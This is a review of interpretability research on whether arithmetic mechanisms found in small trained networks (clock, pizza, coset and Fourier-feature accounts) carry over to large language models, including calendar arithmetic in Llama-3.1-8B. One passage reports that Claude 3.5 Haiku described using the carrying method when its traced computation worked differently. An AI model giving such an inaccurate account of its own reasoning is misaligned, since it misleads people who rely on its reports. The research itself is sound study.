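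Shared attention heads are weak evidence that a finding carries over from one task to another, unless unrelated tasks share fewer of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole attention heads, rely heavily on the same components whatever the task. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task but varied more between examples.

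### Natural models

Small-scale experiments can't show by themselves that a result holds at large scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about proxy models, which are trained with the same recipe as a large model but far less computing power. An experiment on a proxy model can identify a real cause (high internal validity), but only a test at larger scale can show whether the same cause operates in the target model (external validity).

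Small models can be good proxies for large ones. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But several studies found that such predictions hold only when the mix of training data stays the same. A one-layer network trained on modular addition differs from a large model in task and data as well as scale, so it is a much more distant proxy than these small models.

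A negative result in a natural model is hard to interpret. The model may use another mechanism or perform the task too poorly to have one, or the search method may have failed. Researchers can narrow down the cause by confirming that the model performs the task and by trying the method on a network with a known mechanism. A positive result is easier to interpret for a mechanism than for a method. Interventions can confirm that a proposed circuit matters, but when the true mechanism is unknown, researchers have to test a method's explanations by checking whether they predict new results.

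### Predictions fixed before looking

Researchers who have seen the results can nearly always find a sense in which a finding carried over. Trott lists five such senses, so a researcher who finds a mismatch in position can point to a match in timing instead. *Reproducibility* (2025) explains that presenting such after-the-fact explanations as predictions makes researchers overconfident and produces more false positives. Preregistration prevents this by having researchers record their predictions and planned test beforehand.

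In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) preregistered predictions about how small language models gain and lose grammatical rules. Their main network had 11.5 million parameters and was trained on web text. By step 925, it had learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and scored 94% on such sentences. By step 3,500, it scored almost zero because the general preference for "he" had overridden the rule. Li and Sreedhar then applied the same test to public models from other laboratories, including Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

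The researchers had made four predictions about the public models, and two held. The smaller the Pythia model, the more completely it lost the rule, and from 410 million parameters upwards the collapse disappeared. Predictions about exact magnitudes were less successful, though one missed by only 0.008. Across the study, 22 predictions passed, 12 failed, and 8 couldn't be scored because a validity check had failed. The failures included both ranking predictions from the researchers' theory of how frequent the evidence for a rule must be for the rule to survive. This was partly because the counting procedure they had committed to missed the girls' names in the web text entirely. Reporting all the results separates the order by size, which carried over, from what did not. Reporting only the successes would have made the theory look much stronger.

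In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) applied the same discipline to known algorithmic tasks inside a natural model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks included finding the next or previous item among the numbers 0 to 15 and among the letters a to p, wrapping round at the ends. Shan tested whether the model represents "previous instead of next" in a form that works for both numbers and letters.

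For example, Shan took the model's activations for "previous" with the number 3 and subtracted those for "next". He then added the difference to the activations of a run that asked for the letter after i. If the difference encoded the operation, the model's answer should shift from j towards h. To check that any shift came from the operation, Shan compared it with the effects of random changes of the same size and of differences between the wrong pair of operations.

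Before examining the confirmation data, Shan fixed a list of 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations. Five passed on the first set of data and three on the second, but only one passed on both: switching from next to previous between numbers and letters, with one style of prompt. It remained significant after a correction for the 36 candidates (p = 0.007). On the second set, 30 combinations failed the requirements for accurate answers and never reached the causal test, so the other 35 cannot all be counted as refutations. Shan repeated the successful test with different software and got the same numbers. This makes a coding error less likely but adds no evidence about other models, since the model and layers were the same.

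## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

The weakest claim that a mechanism generalises is that other small networks trained on the same task also contain it. If they don't, there is little reason to look for it in a language model. Nanda and colleagues found the circle algorithm in every training run for addition modulo 113, but they kept the network's design fixed. When other researchers changed the design slightly, they found what they took to be a different algorithm.

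### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to always give both numbers the same weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention then added the two angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the clock. They call the other network's algorithm the pizza, because it works with points inside the circle.

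To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour dial, the network would take the midpoint of the straight line between them, which lies halfway from the centre to the 7. For 12 and 2, the midpoint lies in the direction of the 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on the dial, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on the line through 1 and 7. Every other sum has its own line through the centre, so the line nearest to the midpoint gives the answer. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

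Finding a midpoint takes only addition, which fixed attention can do. The network must then treat the two ends of each line alike, and for this it needs absolute values. Two neurons can supply one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, a simplified pizza can compute

½|cos(wa) + cos(wb)| − ½|sin(wa) + sin(wb)| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b))

and a similar expression for the sine. At one frequency, the two algorithms therefore give a candidate c these scores:

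- clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The pizza algorithm's extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Yip and colleagues also found this factor in their networks with fixed attention. It is close to zero when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On the dial, 4 and 10 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 1 and 7, so the midpoint cannot distinguish the first pair's sum, 2, from the second's, 8. The network reduces this problem by using several circles, because two numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

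Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so a small change to either embedding should affect the scores in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the other. The pizza algorithm's score for the right answer should also depend on a − b, and this dependence was strong only in the network with fixed attention.

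When the circles were tested one at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores of the network with fixed attention, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. With a single circle, this network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed at the differences where the pizza formula predicts a weak signal.

Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, on different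 circles.

This map leaves out most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed their strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, so the clock and pizza algorithms are not the only ways to add modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues left those other algorithms for later work.

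### Matrices or cosets

Researchers disagreed more sharply about group multiplication, because two teams gave incompatible explanations of networks with the same design and training. The networks worked with rearrangements of five or six objects, but the dispute is easier to follow with three cards. The six ways to shuffle three cards form a group, and the task is to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row.

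A representation replaces every shuffle with a matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. For three cards, the three places can be drawn as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Swapping two cards then reflects the triangle, and moving all three cards round rotates it. Each reflection or rotation can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 2 for the shuffle that changes nothing, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation.

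Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices for the shuffles a and b, multiply them, and multiply the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer c. If c is correct, the final product is the identity matrix, whose trace is 2. Otherwise the trace is 0 or −1. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the clock's score.

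The other explanation uses cosets. Two of the six shuffles leave card 3 in place 3. Any combination of the two also leaves it there, so they form a smaller group inside the larger one. Another two shuffles send card 3 to place 1, and the last two send it to place 2. These three pairs are cosets of the smaller group. Sorting the shuffles by which card ends up in place 3 gives a similar set of cosets.

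*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) argues that networks only keep track of such sets. Suppose a network has to check whether card 3 ends up in place 1. It can compare the place where the first shuffle puts card 3 with the place from which the second shuffle takes the card for place 1. If they are the same, card 3 ends up in place 1. A neuron can make this comparison by giving the three places the values 1, 0 and −1 and subtracting one value from the other. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a second neuron subtracts in the opposite order. Both neurons output zero only if card 3 ends up in place 1. Nine such checks, one for each combination of card and place, identify the combined shuffle without multiplying any matrices.

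Both teams supported their explanations with interventions. Chughtai and colleagues studied one network for five objects in detail. The traces of two representations explained 85% of the variation in the network's scores, and the team recovered the product matrices from its activations almost exactly. When they removed the larger representation's product from the activations, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found similar patterns in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups.

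Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. Nearly all the neurons took only a few distinct values, and almost the same value for every shuffle in a coset. In 126 of the 128 networks, removing all the neurons without this pattern did not change accuracy. They found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, which only records whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps.

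Much of the evidence for matrices fits cosets equally well. In the three-card example, a correct candidate matches the correct answer on the positions of all three cards, a candidate that differs by a swap matches on one, and the others match on none. These counts of 3, 1 and 0 are always exactly one more than the traces 2, 0 and −1, so someone who looked only at the scores could not tell whether a network had multiplied matrices or counted matching positions. Recovering the matrices doesn't distinguish the two either, because anyone who knows where every card ends up can calculate the triangle's matrix with weighted sums.

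Stander and colleagues therefore looked for interventions on which the two explanations differ. They replaced every ReLU with an absolute value, which the networks had never used in training. Accuracy stayed perfect and the average loss fell by a factor of about five million. The coset explanation would lead one to expect this improvement, since an absolute value lets one neuron compute what would otherwise take two, but the matrix multiplication explanation would not. Even so, Stander and colleagues concluded that it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

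### A combined explanation and a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that connects the two explanations. The matrices in these networks rearrange a small set of vectors. In the card example, the vectors point to the triangle's three corners, and every rotation or reflection moves each corner to a corner. In networks trained on four objects, they found vectors that form a tetrahedron.

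A neuron's weight for a shuffle depends on where the shuffle moves one of these corners, measured along a fixed direction. The weight can take at most three values because there are only three corners, and it is the same for all shuffles that move the corner to the same place, which form a coset. Chughtai and colleagues had found the representation that the corners belong to, and Stander and colleagues had found the small number of values. In the combined circuit, the network has at least one neuron for every pair of corners, and together these neurons favour the candidate answer that cancels out with the two input shuffles.

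Wu and colleagues then used the explanation to prove minimum accuracies for their networks, following the approach Gross and colleagues had developed for the network that finds the largest number. For 45% of the networks trained on five objects, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times faster than checking all 14,400 inputs. Wu and colleagues could not derive any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

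This result favours the combined explanation, but it doesn't show that the earlier ones were false. An explanation can be correct and still say too little about the sizes of the weights to support a proof. More than half of the networks also lack such a strong guarantee, either because they work differently or because the proof assumes the worst case for small deviations. The method does at least let researchers compare the three explanations by a standard that doesn't depend on which patterns they find convincing.

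Chughtai and colleagues distinguished between strong and weak universality, a distinction that still holds despite the dispute. Strong universality would mean that all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality means that they all draw on one family of circuits, but each network selects from it somewhat arbitrarily. Over 50 training runs on five objects, networks differed in which representations they learned and in how many, which counts against the strong version. The weak version depends on a correct description of the family, and the later work changed that description.

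### One algorithm for modular addition

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and the number must be 10 because that is the only place where the two cosets overlap.

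A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so it has no useful cosets of this kind. McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. For example, with modulus 113 and frequency 14, the numbers 3, 11 and 19 are near neighbours, so a neuron tuned to that frequency responds similarly to all three. The correct answer lies where the approximate cosets for all the frequencies overlap.

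The theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues assume that the network adds up equally strong cosines at m randomly chosen frequencies. They prove that, with probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores more than δm below the right one if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. With n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. Squaring the modulus, to 12,769, only doubles the number to eight. In experiments with prime and composite moduli, the number of frequencies in clocks, pizzas and MLPs did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

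McCracken and colleagues also tested the pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, they could approximate almost every neuron's input as a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, both with the same frequency. In the MLPs, replacing the neurons in every layer with such waves generally left accuracy unchanged. Approximating later layers of the transformers also required waves in the sum *a* + *b*. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

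The one clear exception to the logarithmic rule is MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding. They use all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduces the number of frequencies used, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

Part of McCracken and colleagues' result also follows from their definitions. A wave is positive on some stretch of its circle, and any such stretch counts as an approximate coset. So any neuron that computes a wave will respond to an approximate coset, whatever algorithm it is part of. The informative findings are that the neurons compute waves at all and that the number of frequencies grows so slowly. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn approximate cosets, but note that they have not explored the many groups between modular addition and the full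 set of rearrangements.

### Comparing shapes

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., December 2025), several of the same researchers make the stronger claim that clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm and that the pure clock does not arise naturally in training.

The researchers took all the neurons that share a frequency and treated their inputs as coordinates. Each of the 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59 becomes a point, and the points form a shape. If the waves in a and b always have the same offset within a neuron, the shape is a disc of the pizza's midpoints. If the offsets are independent, it is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A pure clock would produce a circle, because it would already have added the angles. They can tell these shapes apart by counting holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent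 loops and an enclosed space.

Across hundreds of networks, transformers with fixed or ordinary attention mostly formed discs in the first layer, as did MLPs that received the sum of the two embeddings. MLPs that received the embeddings side by side formed a torus instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. In deeper networks, all four designs moved towards a circle.

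This is good evidence that ordinary attention does less of the multiplication than it would under the clock account. It is also consistent with the network for addition modulo 113, where only two of the four attention heads computed products. But "the same algorithm" is too strong a description, because the two kinds of transformer still differed on every statistical comparison in the study. The difference was small for the neurons' offsets but large for the symmetry test that Zhong and colleagues introduced. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that, with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons receive a wave in a + b, which is part of what a clock computes.

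To include the MLPs that form a torus, they propose that all these networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle in different ways. Agreement at that level is almost guaranteed, because two inputs that each lie on a circle together form a torus, and the possible answers lie on a circle. Any network that represents numbers this way and adds them correctly has to map the torus to the circle.

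### The same arithmetic in an image generator

A more demanding test keeps the task but changes what the network produces. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of W and C, for example, the model had to draw a B, because 22 + 2 is 1 modulo 23.

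When each letter had one fixed picture, a one-layer model learned Fourier features at four frequencies. Attention combined them into products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb) before the next nonlinear step. Along the directions associated with the correct picture, the trigonometric formulas for addition explained between 87% and 96% of the variation. This seems closer to the clock algorithm than the pizza algorithm, so the claim that clocks don't arise naturally may hold only for the designs that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained.

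With 256 different pictures per letter, the same design failed to generalise, even when Kim and colleagues made it wider. It succeeded once they added a layer before attention, which grouped the pictures more clearly by letter. The model with the added layer did the arithmetic in the early steps of removing noise and refined the picture in the later steps. Kim and colleagues showed this by inserting a partly noisy picture of a wrong answer at different steps. The model could often correct it at early steps, but never from step 20 of 50 onwards. At about that point, the activations also stopped being concentrated on a few frequencies.

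The mechanism therefore carried over to a network with a very different output, but the task was still modular addition. Kim and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happens on other tasks.

### How much detail two networks have to share

All these comparisons depend on a researcher's description of the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to test whether two networks share an explanation without first saying what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They measure how closely networks resemble each other by how well a linear formula can translate one's activations into the other's. Two networks score near 1 if a network resembles its own variants no more closely than it resembles the other network, and near 0 if it always resembles its own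 variants more closely.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks built to decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. As a group, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while sorting and counting algorithms scored only 0.01 with each other. The measure can therefore detect that two algorithms are related without being identical, which is the kind of answer needed to resolve the dispute over clocks and pizzas. But it requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant, so a mistake in finding the circuit could distort the score.

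Their theory also explains why such disputes are hard to settle. They define the compression of an explanation as the largest distance between any two networks that fit it. If the explanation completely copies one network's computation, only that network fits and compression is zero. If it describes only the inputs and outputs, every network that gives the right answers fits, and the explanation conveys nothing about how they work. Explanations of modular addition lie between these extremes.

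| Description | Networks that share it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The particular frequencies and their strengths | Usually one training run | The score of each candidate answer |
| Clock or pizza | Some of the networks with circular embeddings | Which pairs of numbers produce a weak signal |
| Approximate cosets | Most of the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained | Roughly how many frequencies a network needs |
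| A map from a torus to a circle | Any network with circular embeddings that adds correctly | Little beyond the correct answers |

A broader description is sometimes more useful. Someone about to train a network with a new modulus can use approximate cosets to estimate how many frequencies it will learn, but knowing the five frequencies that one network learned for modulus 113 would be little help. However, an engineer who wanted to make the network smaller by removing some of its circles would need to know that the pizza algorithm is unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and couldn't learn this from approximate cosets. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on which predictions have to hold for both.

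Chughtai and colleagues hope that real tasks have a "periodic table" of universal features, of which each network learns a different subset. Nobody has such a list for language. Mathematicians had already listed the possible representations of groups before any network was trained, and researchers still disagreed about how networks use them.

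## Do large language models use the mechanisms found in small networks?

Arithmetic is the best test case because researchers know in detail how small networks add modulo a prime, and language models can add too. But language models learned arithmetic from text, where people write numbers in base 10 and sums do not wrap round. If a language model still adds by representing numbers as angles on circles, it uses a mechanism also found in one-layer networks.

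### Rough size and exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an early language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on adding numbers up to 260, with the problems phrased in words ("Put together 15 and 93"), until it solved 99.74% of unseen examples. They then converted the output of each attention layer and MLP into scores for the possible answers, and took the Fourier transform of those scores.

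A few waves stood out. Long waves raised the scores of all numbers near the correct answer, 108. Short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by the period. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the scores of even numbers. If the long waves narrow the answer to between 104 and 112, and a wave of period 10 raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 108 fits both.

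To check that the model relied on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

| Filtered layers | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes fitted the explanation. Removing long waves from the MLPs typically made the model wrong by 10, 50 or 100, but it still got the last digit right. Removing short waves from attention made it wrong by less than 6. So the Fourier part of the work on modular addition did generalise to some extent, contrary to Nanda's guess.

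The waves, however, came from pre-training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the GPT-2-XL design on the same additions from random starting weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy, often missed by one, and showed no short waves. GPT-2 Small reached 53.95% when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when its number embeddings were copied from the pre-trained model and held fixed. In the small networks, training on modular addition itself produced the circles, at frequencies that varied from run to run. A theory of why modular addition leads to circles may therefore not explain why language models have them.

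Zhou and colleagues also found short waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they had not trained further, when the prompt included four worked examples. For closed models, they could only look at mistakes. All the errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, which is consistent with the models getting the remainder right and the rough size wrong. This is weak evidence, because forgetting to carry in ordinary column addition produces the same kind of error.

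### A helix and perhaps a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed a fuller account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights each, testing them on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

They described the activations for a number a using nine quantities, which are a itself and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair places a on a circle, and including a itself stretches the circle into a helix. On the helix of period 10, the numbers 17 and 27 have the same angle but sit at different heights.

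To test this description, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on an addition problem and replaced the activations for the first number with the helix's approximation of those for another number. This raised the score of the new sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the other number's real activations, 6.13 for a generic compression and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix thus kept most of what the model needed for addition. However, the generic compression did better than the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

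Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the rest of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, the helix for a + b, which has nine dimensions, described the activations at the last position better than a generic compression with 27.

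They call this the clock algorithm, but they haven't fully shown that it is. The clock differs from the pizza algorithm in how it combines the two numbers, and they could not isolate this step. They suppose that the MLPs use the trigonometric formulas for adding angles, but the pizza networks also received numbers on circles and produced the answer on a circle, without using those formulas. The evidence for the algorithm is therefore incomplete, although the evidence for the code is good. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b also had less effect than in the other two models.

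### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They concluded that these models have no single algorithm for arithmetic.

Nikankin and colleagues used patching to find the components of Llama3-8B that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. These components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on average. In the second half of the network, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough to get the answers right. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule when their activity was plotted against the two numbers in the question. One became active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to a particular remainder. For 226 − 68, many such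 rules each add a little to the score of 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on questions to which the rule applied from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other questions fell by less. The rules appeared gradually during training. In Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, but they could start only at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest saved version that did arithmetic well.

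Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar in a deployed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path produced a rough estimate of the sum. A parallel path computed the last digit using features that act like entries in a table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Combining the two paths' results gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one rather than these two paths.

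These accounts agree more than their titles suggest. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers can be described as following either a rule of thumb or a wave of period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves in a, b and a + b to GPT-J's most important neurons, and the fits kept about 75% of the real neurons' performance. Claude's two paths resemble the division between long and short waves in GPT-2-XL.

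The clock and heuristics accounts disagree about how the neurons work together. In the clock account, they jointly represent the sum for later layers to use. In the heuristics account, each neuron separately raises the scores of a set of answers. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues don't settle this, because removing the neurons that are active on a question should damage the answer under either account. The last-digit table is a separate alternative. There are only 100 pairs of digits, so a model could store the results without any trigonometry.

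There may also be no single correct account of how a language model performs a task. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models' outputs generally come from parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, and that several combinations of these mechanisms can each be enough for the same task. If so, showing that one mechanism contributes to addition would not rule out the others.

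### Six months after August

Calendar questions test transfer more directly because they are modular, with months repeating after 12. Language models represent the months on a circle in calendar order, a pattern that theorists trace to the statistics of text. The work on small networks therefore suggests that, to find the month six months after August, a model should move halfway round the circle to February.

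Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

They tested questions about months, weekdays and hours, as well as plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. For shifts of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. Most mistakes occurred when the answer had to wrap round. The model was also surprisingly bad at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24.

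Feucht and colleagues searched each layer, at the last position of the prompt, for a few directions that carried one quantity: the starting month, the shift or the answer. They kept the model's weights fixed and used a program to adjust the directions until swapping the activations along them between two prompts had the expected effect. For example, if the directions carry the starting month, replacing April's part of the activations in "two months after April" with October's part from "six months after October" should change the answer from June to December.

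Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the shift worked more than 95% of the time on the calendar tasks. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the answer began to work. Plain addition followed a similar pattern, although the researchers had run a separate search for each task. The inputs are evidently combined in layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25, too late for the circle to have been used to combine them.

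**Swapping between sums and months.** This kind of search can also find directions that happen to work but play no part in the normal calculation. Feucht and colleagues therefore also patched between tasks. They ran the model on "6+8=" and moved the part that carried the answer into a question about months. If the model handles months as numbers at this stage, it should answer February whatever the question was. When they patched at layer 18, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% for all three calendar tasks.

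The reverse swap is more informative about the algorithm. Moving the result for "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model output 14. The model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting odd outputs such as 114 instead of 14. Questions with the same month as their answer could give different numbers, such as 3 and 15 for March, a difference that a mechanism working modulo 12 would have lost. The model had often found the right sum even when its final answer was wrong. For questions it failed, such as "twenty months after October", the swap revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases.

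Feucht and colleagues then looked for how the model represents the sum, n. Using only plain additions, they trained probes to read the sine and cosine of 2πn/T from the activations for every period T from 1 to 150. The probes worked reliably for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

They then used these probes to change the sum in calendar questions. For example, "Four months after March" gives 7, or July, and turning the circles to the angles for 6 should change the answer to June. Probability did shift towards the intended answers for months, weekdays and hours, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by the company where many of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote. Enlarged circles could control the answer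 even if the model normally uses something else as well.

Finally, they identified 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of its neurons, whose outputs point strongly along the directions that carry the sum. Switching off these 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, so the group with period 5 produces the angle for 2. Each neuron in the group adds a vector in its own direction, with a length that depends on the inputs, and together these vectors sum to one at the right angle. Two of the neurons handle odd and even sums. Without them, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer.

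Llama's MLPs can also combine two inputs more easily than the MLP in the modulo 113 network. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons read the starting point with one sum and the shift with the other. The clock's formulas need products of this kind, so these neurons might implement them, but Feucht and colleagues did not show that they do. On plain addition, all 28 neurons mix the two inputs in both sums.

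### What carried over

The periodic code carried over from the small networks, and the one-step algorithm did not.

| | Network for addition modulo 113 | Llama-3.1-8B on months |
|---|---|---|
| How numbers are stored | Circles whose frequencies vary between training runs | Circles whose periods suit base 10 |
| How they are combined | Directly in the task's own modulus | By an ordinary sum, followed by a conversion |
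| Two sums with the same answer | The same angles | Different angles (3 and 15 for March) |

Addition on a circle of 113 positions wraps around automatically, as it would on a circle of 12 months. But 14 and 2 have different angles on circles of period 5 and 10, so the model still has to convert 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how it does this, but the step is evidently unreliable, since the model often finds the sum and then names the wrong month.

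A researcher who assumed that the language model used the small network's algorithm would have looked for a rotating 12-month circle and misread the model. The earlier work was still useful. Goodfire says its team would not have found the mechanism without knowing that language models store numbers as Fourier features, and the team found it using Fourier analysis and ablation, the same tools that had worked on the modulo 113 network.

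Language models often seem to reuse one calculation across tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits in five language models. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, but spelling out the same expression without calculating it used a different circuit. These circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, so the comparison doesn't show that the two calculations use the same neurons or the same encoding.

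### Other models and other questions

Feucht and colleagues warn that their mechanism may be specific to Llama-3.1-8B, and later evidence supports some caution. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 directions that control answers to sums in Gemma4-12B-it, a model that accepts text and images. The 11 directions that best matched Fourier features recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B.

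This may partly reflect how the models write numbers. Llama has a single token for every number up to 999, while Gemma writes one digit at a time. Juan and colleagues also measured Gemma's activations in layer 43 of 48, just before the first digit of the answer, so the model may have used Fourier features earlier. They found that these activations already encoded more of the answer than its first digit. For two numbers with the same first digit, they could change the second digit as intended without changing the first in 77.6% of cases.

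Different questions about months may also require different calculations. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that never state how many months to add. For example, given that a conference runs from January to March, the model must name the month that comes the same length of time after May. It has to infer the two-month gap and add it to May.

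Arora and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B every combination of three months and used averages to separate the effect of each month from the effect of particular combinations. In the middle layers, the joint effect of the first two months depended mainly on the gap between them, and removing this effect sharply reduced accuracy. Around layers 17 and 18, the joint effect of all three months became organised by the answer, and from then on accuracy depended on this three-month effect. They found the same progression in six other models.

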